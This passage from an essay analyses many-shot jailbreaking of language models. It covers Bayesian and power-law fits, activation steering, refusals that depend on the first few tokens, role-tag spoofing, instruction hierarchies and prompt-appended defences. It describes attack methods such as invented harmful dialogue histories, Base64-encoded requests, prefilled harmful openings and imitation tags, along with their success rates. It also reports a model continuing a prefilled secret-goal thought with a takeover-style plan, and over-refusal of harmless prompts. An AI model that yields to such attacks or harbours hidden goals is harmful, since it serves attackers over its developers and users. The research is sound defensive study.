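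### Fitting a prior to the curve

If models do update on examples as Bayes' theorem requires, it should be possible to work backwards from a many-shot curve to the prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for this purpose. With the two behaviours above, the probability of a harmful answer after *n* harmful examples is

[λ·p_H^(w·n + 1) + (1 − λ)·p_S^(w·n + 1)] / [λ·p_H^(w·n) + (1 − λ)·p_S^(w·n)]

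This is just the average of p_H and p_S, weighted by the posterior. The three kinds of quantity in it each have a meaning:

- λ is the prior.
- p_H and p_S are the per-example probabilities, meaning how likely a harmful example is under each behaviour.
- *w* is the learning efficiency, which sets how much of a full Bayesian update one example produces. Arora and colleagues added it because examples consist of many tokens and some are more informative than others.

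Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000, p_H is 0.9 and p_S is 0.01. The two behaviours become equally likely when w·n reaches 2.05. An ideal learner with w = 1 reaches that point after about two examples, and one with w = 0.02 after about 102. The curve treats all examples as identical, a simplification that a power law also makes.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small networks trained from scratch on an artificial language. Five random processes generated the text equally often, so the correct priors were equal. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and longer examples gave a higher learning efficiency. The researchers then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. For comparison, they also fitted the power law of Anil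 and colleagues, its bounded version, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of *n*.

The figures below are typical errors relative to the average value, so lower is better. The middle column shows each curve's error on the remaining points after it was fitted to the first 5%.

| Curve | Small networks, fitted to all points | Small networks, forecast from first 5% | Seven instruction-tuned models |
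| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law forecasts best on the small networks, which counts in its favour. In the other two columns the four perform almost equally well, and most of the differences on the instruction-tuned models were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues accordingly say that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how models behave, and don't claim to have proved it.

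### Predicting where behaviour flips

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from the same formula for the log odds and change one thing. In the plain version, the hundredth example counts as much as the first. They let each further example count for less, so that evidence grows as a power of *n*:

log odds = b + g·n^s

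Here *b* is the prior as before, *g* is the strength of the evidence, and *s* is between 0 and 1. They write *s* as 1 − α, where α is not the exponent of the many-shot power law. With *s* = 1, the formula is plain Bayesian updating. With *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds 0.05. They call the posterior probability of a behaviour the model's "belief" in it.

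Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the target behaviour becomes the likelier one:

N* = (−b/g)^(1/s)

Take *g* = 1. This table gives N* for two priors and three values of *s*, rounded:

| Prior | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 85 | 7,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | 191 | 36,400 |

When *s* is 0.5, making the prior a hundred times smaller raises the crossover from 85 examples to 191. Halving *s* while keeping the original prior raises it to about 7,200. At 170 tokens a pair, 191 examples take about 32,000 tokens, while 7,200 take about 1.2 million, too many for a million-token window. So slowing how fast evidence accumulates can protect a model far more than making the prior much smaller.

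The same formula produces the sudden rise that the many-shot experiments found. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, *g* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the probability of the harmful behaviour is 0.2% after 8 examples, 1.5% after 25, 10% after 50, 50% after 85 and 89% after 128.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples. They used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, one for each persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the language model would make a given statement, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" show how far it has adopted the persona.

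They also changed the prior directly with activation steering. They averaged the language model's internal activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, took the difference between the averages as a direction for the persona, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model ran. In their mathematical model, steering with strength *m* adds a·m to the log odds regardless of the examples, which has the same effect as changing the prior. This moves the crossover to (−(a·m + b)/g)^(1/s).

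Across the five personas, the fitted model's probabilities correlated at 0.98 with Llama's on steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97 across steering strengths. Steering in favour of the persona moved the curve left, steering against it moved the curve right, and the effects of steering and examples added up on the log-odds scale. This may be the best evidence that examples and training act on a common quantity, because examples and steering are very different interventions that need not combine so simply.

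The correlation of 0.97 shows only that predictions rise and fall with the observations, so crossovers predicted at twice their true value would still score perfectly. The held-out data were new steering strengths, not longer prompts, so this tested interpolation. Bigelow and colleagues also chose behaviours that they expected Llama to learn almost completely within 128 examples, and fitted averages over many questions. The formula has not been tested on a behaviour that safety training strongly resists, such as giving weapons instructions.

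Steering worked at only one or a few layers, broke down at large strengths, and had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

### How well the Bayesian account holds up

Plain Bayesian updating learns too fast. Once H is the likelier behaviour, every further example cuts the remaining doubt by the same factor. A plain learner that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for H and reaches 50% after 85 examples will reach 99.99% after 170. Under the power law that Anil and colleagues found, learning instead slows as examples accumulate. The learning efficiency *w* of Arora and colleagues can't account for this, because it scales every update by the same amount. The discount *s* partly accounts for it, because it makes each update smaller than the last.

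Two hundred answers in the same voice aren't independent observations, so it is reasonable to discount them somewhat. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* includes a term for this redundancy in its formula. Wolf and colleagues also note that they can replace their assumption of a constant β with one that decays with prompt length. But the particular discount n^s doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. Bigelow and colleagues adopted it to match the slow learning found in earlier work.

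The discount doesn't exactly reproduce the power law of Anil and colleagues either. With *s* = 0.5 in the example above, the negative log-likelihood falls from 0.69 at 85 examples to about 0.001 at 256. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 that passes through the same point would fall only to 0.40. For a one-word answer, that means a probability of 67%, compared with 99.9% under the discount. On the psychopathy questions, where all five of their models gave the malevolent answer nearly every time past 128 examples, the S-shaped curve seems to describe the upper end better. On malicious requests, success rates rose much more gradually, which could mean a different curve or a mixture of requests with different priors.

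A harder problem is that other curves fit as well but imply different priors. A logistic curve of the kind Arora and colleagues tested makes the log odds grow with ln *n* instead of n^s. If it has the same crossover at 85 examples and the same steepness there, it stays within about three percentage points of the discounted Bayesian curve at any number of examples, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. But with one example, the discounted Bayesian curve gives the harmful behaviour a probability of about 1 in 3,700, while the logistic curve gives less than 1 in 700 million. With no examples, the logistic curve gives zero. So a prior read off a fitted curve depends heavily on which curve the researcher chose. Arora and colleagues measured their fits on raw probabilities, so differences this close to zero barely affected the results. Likelihoods measured at very small numbers of examples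 would distinguish the curves better.

Researchers also disagree on whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips and compared their predictions with the correct posteriors. The models often started with a biased prior, which caused most of their error, but they updated broadly as Bayes' theorem requires. Observed flips also outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. This resembles a jailbreak in that examples override a stated rule, although models aren't trained to hold to a particular estimate of a coin's bias.

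Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) dispute the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using the martingale property. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives heads a probability of 60% and then generates ten flips from its own predictions. Its estimate will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average over all runs must stay at 60%, because the learner gets no new information from flips it generated itself. A system whose average drifts is not doing Bayesian inference, even if its learning curve looks good. Arora and colleagues count this work among studies that find different learning algorithms for different tasks, model sizes and stages of training.

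Both results could be right, since a model may follow Bayes' theorem closely on coin flips but not on other tasks. Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't require exact Bayesian inference. The weak-prior view still holds if examples push the log odds steadily in one direction and safety training mainly sets where the log odds start. But if models aren't Bayesian, we shouldn't read the fitted *b* as a probability that the model literally holds, or trust the formula for N* far beyond the lengths at which it has been checked.

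### Three meanings of "weak"

People who call safety training a weak prior may mean any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Whether a few examples are enough to override safety training depends on the size of *b* relative to *g* and *s*, which varies by behaviour. Eight examples made Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time, but it still refused most violent requests after 205. Even a very strong prior can eventually give way. At *g* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, overcoming a prior of 1 in 10^40 takes about 8,500 examples, or 1.4 million tokens, which is more than a million-token window can hold.

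**Any behaviour left possible can be recovered.** Wolf and colleagues claim this, and the formula for N* implies it, because N* is finite whenever *b* is finite and *g* and *s* are positive. It's the broadest of the three and the least practical, because it puts no useful limit on prompt length unless the parameters are known. It also holds only if the harmful behaviour is a persistent character that examples can single out. Experiments can't settle it directly, because a model that still refuses after a million tokens might comply after two million, but a success rate that levelled off well below 100% would count against it.

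**Training doesn't change how fast evidence counts.** If so, safety training would change *b* but leave *g* and *s* alone. This claim matters most to developers, since the table above shows how much protection a smaller *s* would give. It is separate from the question of how many examples are needed. A model with a prior of 1 in 10 and *s* = 0.25 learns slowly from examples but still crosses over after about 23, because it starts close to the crossover point. Arora and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after instruction tuning and found that the prior fell while the posterior still saturated, which supports the claim. The conjecture of Wolf and colleagues is more pessimistic, since by their measurements training may even make evidence count faster.

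Bayes' theorem doesn't require the rate to stay fixed, though. How much an example counts depends on which explanations the model has available. The derivation allowed only two, an assistant that answers harmful requests and one that refuses them. A third possibility is that the assistant refuses but somebody has invented its earlier replies. A long run of harmful exchanges is about as likely under this explanation as under H, so more examples can't shift the odds between them. If the prior of H is one in a million and that of the invented history is one in a thousand, then even after endless examples the model answers harmfully only about 0.1% of the time. Whether safety training gave models a reason to learn the third explanation depends on what kinds of context it included.

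## The view that safety training never covered such contexts

Safety training probably never included conversations in which the assistant had already answered a hundred harmful requests, so the model had no chance to learn how to respond to the next one. On this view, many-shot jailbreaking works because of a gap in training, and its success is little evidence of how firmly the model refuses in the kinds of conversation that training did cover.

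### Abilities that reach further than safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call this kind of failure mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more varied text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. An input that uses one of those abilities can get a competent answer instead of the usual refusal.

Their main example is Base64, an encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful requests in plain English, and 11 of the 32 when the researchers encoded them and asked for encoded answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one encoded request, and 29 of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack because it was better at reading Base64.

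An encoded request contains no examples of a misbehaving assistant, so the weak-prior view doesn't obviously explain why it works. The prior could vary with the type of text, but if training lowered it for plain English and not for Base64, that would itself be a gap in coverage. Prompts that strung many random requests together are more like a many-shot prompt and also contain no misbehaviour. They got GPT-4 to answer 14 of the 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 15.

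This argument is hard to verify because the large developers don't publish their safety training data. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could only say that the data probably lacked such inputs. If the only evidence of a gap in training is the failure itself, the same explanation could be given for any failure. The argument needs independent support, such as a reason why ordinary training would leave this particular gap.

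### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in safety training within single replies. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings account for much of the model's safety, since text that opens this way seldom goes on to give the requested instructions. When the researchers made the pretrained model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

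Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing the probabilities of only the first few tokens. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token of the answer, h₂ the second, and so on. If training brings the first factor down to zero, the whole product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Anything that gets the model past the first token then yields the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their pretrained versions along harmful answers, and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

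Neither of the usual training methods corrects this. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't normally write examples that start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

The remedy was to write the missing examples. Each "safety recovery example" consists of a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 of these. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after between 1 and 100 harmful tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers, to keep it from changing elsewhere. These are the shares of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, in percent:

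| Attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply already starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply already starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The wider training made the model only slightly less useful, as its win rate in a standard comparison with an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Protection improved most against the attack that the recovery examples imitate, but the other two attacks also became less effective, so the training helped somewhat beyond what it covered.

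*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages similarly extended the effect of safety training deeper into responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that even models without such training have some of the necessary information. Its researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant turn partway through an answer and found that the model's activations there clearly separated harmful text from harmless text, especially deeper into the answer. Activations at ordinary generated tokens separated the two much less well. This fits the idea that training did not teach a competent model to act on the harm it can detect, though detecting harm is easier than refusing to continue it.

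### Invented replies as a problem of source

Qi and colleagues' argument about reinforcement learning extends from the start of one reply to a whole conversation, though they didn't test many-shot prompts. Suppose a model in training gives a harmful reply to one request in 1,000, independently each time. Eight harmful replies in a row would then occur once in 10^24 conversations, too rarely to appear in training. Reinforcement learning therefore can't directly shape what the model does after such a history unless developers write the history themselves.

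The model learns from the conversation histories in training to follow the example of earlier assistant turns, because those turns nearly always show its own good conduct. A many-shot prompt fills those turns with text someone else wrote, so the failure is partly that the model mistakes that text for its own.

How much a better sense of authorship would help depends on where the attacker puts the invented replies. An attacker with API access can place them under genuine assistant tags. Even a model that read the tags perfectly would then attribute the replies to the assistant, and the only sign of forgery would be content the model is unlikely to have written. An attacker without API access has to write the whole dialogue inside a user message, which the genuine tags correctly mark as the user's.

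Models often fail to use the genuine tags even when these would show which role a piece of text belongs to. In one experiment, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tracked how a model internally represents the role of each token in a short conversation about gardening. The researchers presented the conversation with correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. When the style of the text and the tags indicated different roles, the model's representation matched the style.

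In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results when they asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags did. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to misleading content than to imitation tags.

The model could get all of these cases right by finding the latest special token that marks the start of a message and reading the role that follows it. Chat formats don't allow ordinary text to contain this token. Edelman and colleagues note that a two-layer network could follow this rule. But judging the role by style, or trusting anything that looks like a tag, works almost as well on ordinary training conversations, so training doesn't push the model toward the correct rule.

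Knowing the source of a reply isn't enough either. Ackerman and Panickssery marked tokens as the user's or the assistant's by adding a vector to the model's activations, and trained the model on tasks that required using these marks. The model learned to output only the assistant's tokens without error, but it became no better at refusing many-shot prompts. A model presumably also has to learn how to act on the fact that a reply isn't its own.

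### Training a model to rank its sources

One way to teach this is to give each source a rank. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, put the system message first, then the user, then the model's own outputs, and tool results last. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic data:

- **Compatible instructions.** They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
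- **Conflicting instructions.** They trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* deliberately left jailbreaks out of its training data, and the trained model's robustness to them still rose by more than 30%. The gain may reflect generalisation from training on conflicts between instructions, but a general wariness of suspicious text could explain it just as well. The tests placed the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest rank, so the ranking gave the model no reason to ignore it. The trained model also did worse than the baseline on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which fits the wariness explanation.

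OpenAI's later training set makes over-refusal harder to learn, partly by rewarding the model for not refusing on some tasks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 Mini on deliberately easy rules that a program can check, such as never saying a certain word. A second model wrote messages designed to make the current version break each rule. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although no training task had asked for judgements about harm. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary chat quality.

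It is less clear whether this helps against many-shot jailbreaking, because a ranking settles conflicts between instructions, and the invented replies only show a pattern without instructing the model to do anything. The ranking used by Guo and colleagues (system, developer, user, tool) leaves out the assistant's earlier replies. Wallace and colleagues rank them below the user, but none of the training data they describe contains invented replies.

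Some later work does treat the conversation's history as a separate source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a 2025 test set, IHEval, that ranks history between the user and tool results. Models did much worse when sources conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. Adding ranks may also lower accuracy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the number of ranks rose from 6 to 12, but the number of conflicts also rose.

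### What wider training should do to the curve

If the failure occurs because safety training never covered such contexts, training on invented histories should teach a model that a run of harmful answers under the assistant's tag is no reason to give another. Each example would then have less effect, which would appear as a smaller exponent α or a higher floor K in the power law C·n^(−α) + K. Training that only raised C would not reduce the examples' effect.

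These outcomes can look identical in a short test. Take C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and compare a model whose training doubles C with one whose training halves α. For a one-word answer, the probabilities of the harmful reply are:

| Examples | Before | C doubled | α halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

At 170 tokens a pair, 4,096 examples take about 700,000 tokens, which fit into a million-token window.

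Ackerman and Panickssery report that fine-tuning on many-shot prompts flattened the curve, while Anil and colleagues found that it only raised the intercept. Anil and colleagues also found that the exponent stayed about the same when they changed the format of the invented dialogue, which presumably took it further from anything in safety training. This result is awkward for the coverage view but doesn't refute it, because safety training had probably covered none of those formats, and the experiment couldn't show what happens when it covers one.

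### Whether training can be wide enough

The main objection is that no training set can include every context. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and it resisted every role-play attack that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried. But for each of 32 requests, at least one of their 28 attacks worked. Attackers can also combine techniques, and 28 make 378 pairs and 3,276 triples. The best combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, compared with 34% for Base64 alone. Each new ability a model gains gives attackers more techniques, so the researchers argue that larger models won't fix the problem and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

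Edelman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model against one attack can give it little or no protection against another. Misleading content and imitation tags both completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning against imitation tags gave no protection against misleading content. Fine-tuning against misleading content raised accuracy on a few kinds of imitation tag, to 36.2% at most, and did nothing against imitations of Qwen's own tags. A small network that they trained from scratch at first judged roles by content and resisted imitation tags. After training against misleading content, it relied on tags instead, real or fake, and the imitations began to work. Edelman and colleagues call adding edge cases to the training data a "brittle" solution.

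Guo and colleagues got more encouraging results, perhaps because their attacker kept adapting to the model during training, which makes a fixed shortcut less useful. After training, paid testers who could revise their attacks still broke the model's rules on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before. They made about 52 attempts per task, compared with 33 before.

The objection counts more against wider training as a cure than against the gap as a cause. A better test would take a model whose training data is public, train it on invented histories of up to, say, 32 examples, and then test it with hundreds of examples, on kinds of harm and in formats that the training left out. There are three informative outcomes:

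- If the curve is flatter everywhere, the model has learned a general rule about invented histories, as the coverage view predicts.
- If the curve only starts higher, the weak-prior view gains.
- If the curve is flatter only at the trained lengths and in the trained formats, a gap was the cause, but developers can't close it by adding examples one kind at a time.

The model would also have to keep learning harmless tasks from examples, since a model that ignored all examples would have a flat curve too. Testing refusals after equally long harmless text would show whether length alone explains any gap.

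## The view that following the context is what the model was trained to do

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in a way that fits what came before, and instruction training rewards it for doing what the prompt asks. Customers depend on both when they show a model the format or style they want. If a malicious user gives a model two hundred exchanges in which an assistant answers everything, and the model then answers one more request, it may be doing what its training rewarded.

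This view is compatible with all the calculations behind the weak-prior view. The two differ on whether the model's update on the context is a defect. If developers want context to control the model, the attack mainly shows that context does control it.

### The optimists' case

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They reject the view that jailbreaks are evidence that AIs are hard to control, because jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". Byrnes (2023) criticized the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and Belrose and others debated it further in the comments.

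The reasoning seems to be that developers steer a model through training and users steer it through prompts. When a prompt undoes a refusal, both methods have worked, and the model has followed whoever steered it last. The developer and the user want different things, but that doesn't make the model uncontrollable.

Belrose and Pope also claim more broadly that AIs will remain much easier to control than humans. They extend this to superhuman AI because they think each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In the comments, Belrose stresses that developers control everything an AI senses and can cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language and return it to an earlier state. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes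 a similar general position, describing AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of without drastic policy interventions.

How reliably a model refuses in ordinary use depends on the behaviour it is asked for. An optimist can argue that a model that complies only after hundreds of invented exchanges will still refuse ordinary users, who don't write them. This fits the results for malicious requests, where a handful of examples had almost no effect, but not those for insults, where a handful was often enough to elicit them.

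### Examples that make a model behave well

Examples can also make a model behave better. Fourteen sample conversations can turn a pretrained model into a rough assistant, and Lin and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result from a few examples with a method called URIAL. These models had no safety training to overcome, though, so the results show that examples can shape how a model responds but don't show how well examples can protect a model from an attacker.

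Wei and colleagues also proposed a defence that works the same way as their attack. The developer collects harmful requests, records how the model refuses them when nobody is attacking it, and puts these pairs in front of every conversation. One or two pairs were enough in their tests. On Llama 2, the defence cut the success rate of an attack that used an algorithmically optimised string of tokens from 21% to 0%.

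They support it with a theorem that uses the same kind of mixture as Wolf and colleagues, with weight λ on the harmful part. To bring the model's expected harmfulness to within ε of the safe part's, it is enough to supply this many refusals:

k = [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)] / Δ

Here Δ is the smallest amount, in log probability, by which an example favours the part it came from. For harmful examples, which bring the model within ε of the harmful part, ln(1/λ) replaces ln(1/(1 − λ)) in the formula.

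With λ at one in a million, ε at 0.1 and Δ at 1, the formulas give 17 harmful examples and 3 refusals. Wei and colleagues use this difference to explain why defence needs fewer examples than attack. But with λ this small, the model is already within a millionth of its safe part before it sees any refusals, so the formula for refusals adds nothing. A defence matters once an attack has raised the weight of the harmful part.

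The log odds formula from the weak-prior view covers that case. If every harmful example adds 1 to the log odds of harmful behaviour and every refusal subtracts 1, the same prior gives

log odds = −13.8 + (harmful examples) − (refusals)

With 32 harmful examples and 10 refusals, the log odds of the harmful behaviour are 8.2, so it is still almost certain. Against 205 harmful examples, the defender would need about 191 refusals to reach even odds. Refusals in the context do lower the odds of harmful behaviour, but by this calculation a few can't outweigh a long attack.

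### Which character is speaking

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model to explain why a model's behaviour can shift either way. On this account, the model learns to write many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that users of a chat product mainly interact with. To predict what a training example will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this reply to this input. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

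Their evidence includes experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and the model also began to express a desire to harm humans. Somebody who secretly puts vulnerabilities into a customer's code is probably not a decent person in other respects, so the training examples were evidence of a malicious Assistant. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, writing much the same code was just following instructions, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

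An assistant that has answered two hundred varied harmful requests in a many-shot prompt probably has no scruples, so the next reply should come from the same character.

Much less text can sometimes bring out another character. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone else wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reply, which began a private thought about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued the thought with a plan to make paperclips, a common goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal, and suggest that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining data. The model still gave an ordinary, helpful answer to the user's question, so the change of character did not affect everything it wrote.

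The insecure-code result also suggests that many-shot prompts should be less effective when the context gives another reason for the harmful replies, such as that an attacker wrote them, because the replies would then be weaker evidence about the Assistant. The two-behaviour Bayesian calculation left out a similar third explanation, that somebody invented the history.

The persona account doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is a defect, because it doesn't specify how firmly post-training fixes the Assistant's character. It can be true of a model whose Assistant changes after ten examples and of one whose Assistant stays the same after ten thousand. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the account is.

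### Adding text to the prompt

A developer deploying a model can add text to every prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this on requests about deception, with 205 harmful examples in the prompt. Adding examples of refusals before the attack, as Wei and colleagues had proposed, lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%. Adding written warnings about jailbreaking before and after the attack lowered it from 61% to 2%. Shorter attacks followed a similar trend. The 61% is lower than the 73% in their main results for the same category and length. They did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful, and warnings in every conversation might make it refuse more harmless requests.

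Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose an even smaller addition, which they call SafeEnd. Before the model replies, the developer appends one fixed exchange after the user's final question, in which a user asks how to get round system security checks and the assistant refuses in two short sentences. The same exchange is used for every model and attack.

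These figures are the percentages of harmful requests on which a many-shot attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench.

| Added text | Tested by | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal examples before the attack | Anil and colleagues | 61 | 54 |
| Warnings before and after the attack | Anil and colleagues | 61 | 2 |
| Ten refusal examples | Chen and colleagues | 63.5 | 55.0 |
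| One refusal at the start | Chen and colleagues | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| One refusal in the middle | Chen and colleagues | 63.5 | 42.5 |
| One refusal after the final question | Chen and colleagues | 63.5 | 4.2 |

Measured by the fall in percentage points, the same refusal was about eleven times as effective after the final question as at the start of the prompt. This is a problem for the simple log odds formula, which adds up the examples and gives the same total in any order. Text near the end of the prompt evidently has more effect. The warnings fit this pattern, since part of their text came after the attack, but Anil and colleagues did not report a separate result for warnings placed only before it. The warnings are also instructions, unlike the refusal examples, so their success can't be attributed to position alone.

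SafeEnd also lowered the attack's success rate on the other models Chen and colleagues tested, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Llama, the rate stayed at or below 4.2% as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples. SafeEnd had little effect on Llama's usefulness. Llama's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K went from 78.1 to 77.8, and its rate of refusing harmless questions that look dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. These results also suggest that the model doesn't simply repeat the refusal it has just read, at least for ordinary questions. A harmless question at the end of a long harmful conversation would be a harder test.

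There are several reasons not to take the numbers at face value:

- **The number of examples is unclear.** Chen and colleagues label the main results as 32-example attacks, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 examples. They put Qwen at 22.0% with 32 examples and at 39.5% with 256.
- **Some results are suspiciously uniform.** They also tried two attacks that work on the model over several turns of conversation. SafeEnd reduced the success rate to exactly 0.0% for both attacks, on all four models and both sets of requests, even where it had been 100%.
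- **The refusal matches the attack's format.** Every harmful question in the examples opened with the words "How can I", and so does the question in SafeEnd. A refusal in a different format from the examples might work less well.
- **The attacker didn't adapt.** The appended text never changes, so an attacker who learned it could design a prompt around it. Chen and colleagues leave more adaptive attackers to future work.

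Their judge was a classifier, LlamaGuard-3, and they acknowledge that it can err in both directions.

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd by treating examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning, as Millière did. They tracked the model's internal activations for a fixed harmful request and plotted them on two axes fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example before it, the request lay among the harmful prompts, and it moved progressively to the harmless side as the number of examples rose to sixteen. If the axes capture how the model represents harmfulness, the examples change its representation of the request, whereas under the persona account we would expect a change in the assistant's character. But prompts the model refuses probably differ from those it answers along the same axes, so the movement may only reflect that the model is about to comply.

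The mathematical part of their argument is weaker. They define the model's activations after reading the examples as the activations it would have after a small training step on them, and then show that a training step moves activations in the direction of training. This definition assumes the equivalence the argument is meant to establish, and they rely on earlier work to support it. Their formula also averages over the examples, so if a hundred similar examples give the same average as ten, the formula doesn't explain why the attack gets stronger with length. The measured results for SafeEnd don't depend on this derivation.

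### Control by whom

If later text has more influence on the model, a developer who can add the last words to every prompt has an advantage over the attacker. This supports the optimists, because the responsiveness to context that makes the attack possible also makes a simple defence possible. However, the defence depends on the developer assembling the prompt, so someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computer can leave it out.

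Sam Marks, who later co-wrote the persona account, objected to the jailbreak argument in a comment on Byrnes. If, for example, a developer wants a model that never produces racist text, whatever the input, and a little adversarial pressure gets it to produce some, then the attacker has aligned the model with their wishes and the developer has failed to. Marks suggests that part of the cause is a leftover tendency from pretraining to produce plausible continuations of web text, and he counts removing such tendencies as part of alignment. On this view, even if pretraining taught the model to go along with its context, the jailbreak is still an alignment failure, because safety training was supposed to change that.

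Another commenter replied that humans keep control because a human has to carry out the jailbreak. This is a fair point against reading many-shot jailbreaking as a sign that models have aims of their own. But it matters which human has control. A deployed model's context can include text from the developer, a business that builds on the model, users, and strangers whose web pages it reads. If any of them can reverse a disposition by writing enough text, people who shouldn't control the model can steer it too.

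Developers need a model that lets each author decide some things and not others, so that a user's examples can set a format without switching off refusals. The optimists' argument shows that models respond to context, but not that they can limit that response according to who wrote the text or what it concerns. Many-shot jailbreaking is evidence that the models tested often couldn't.

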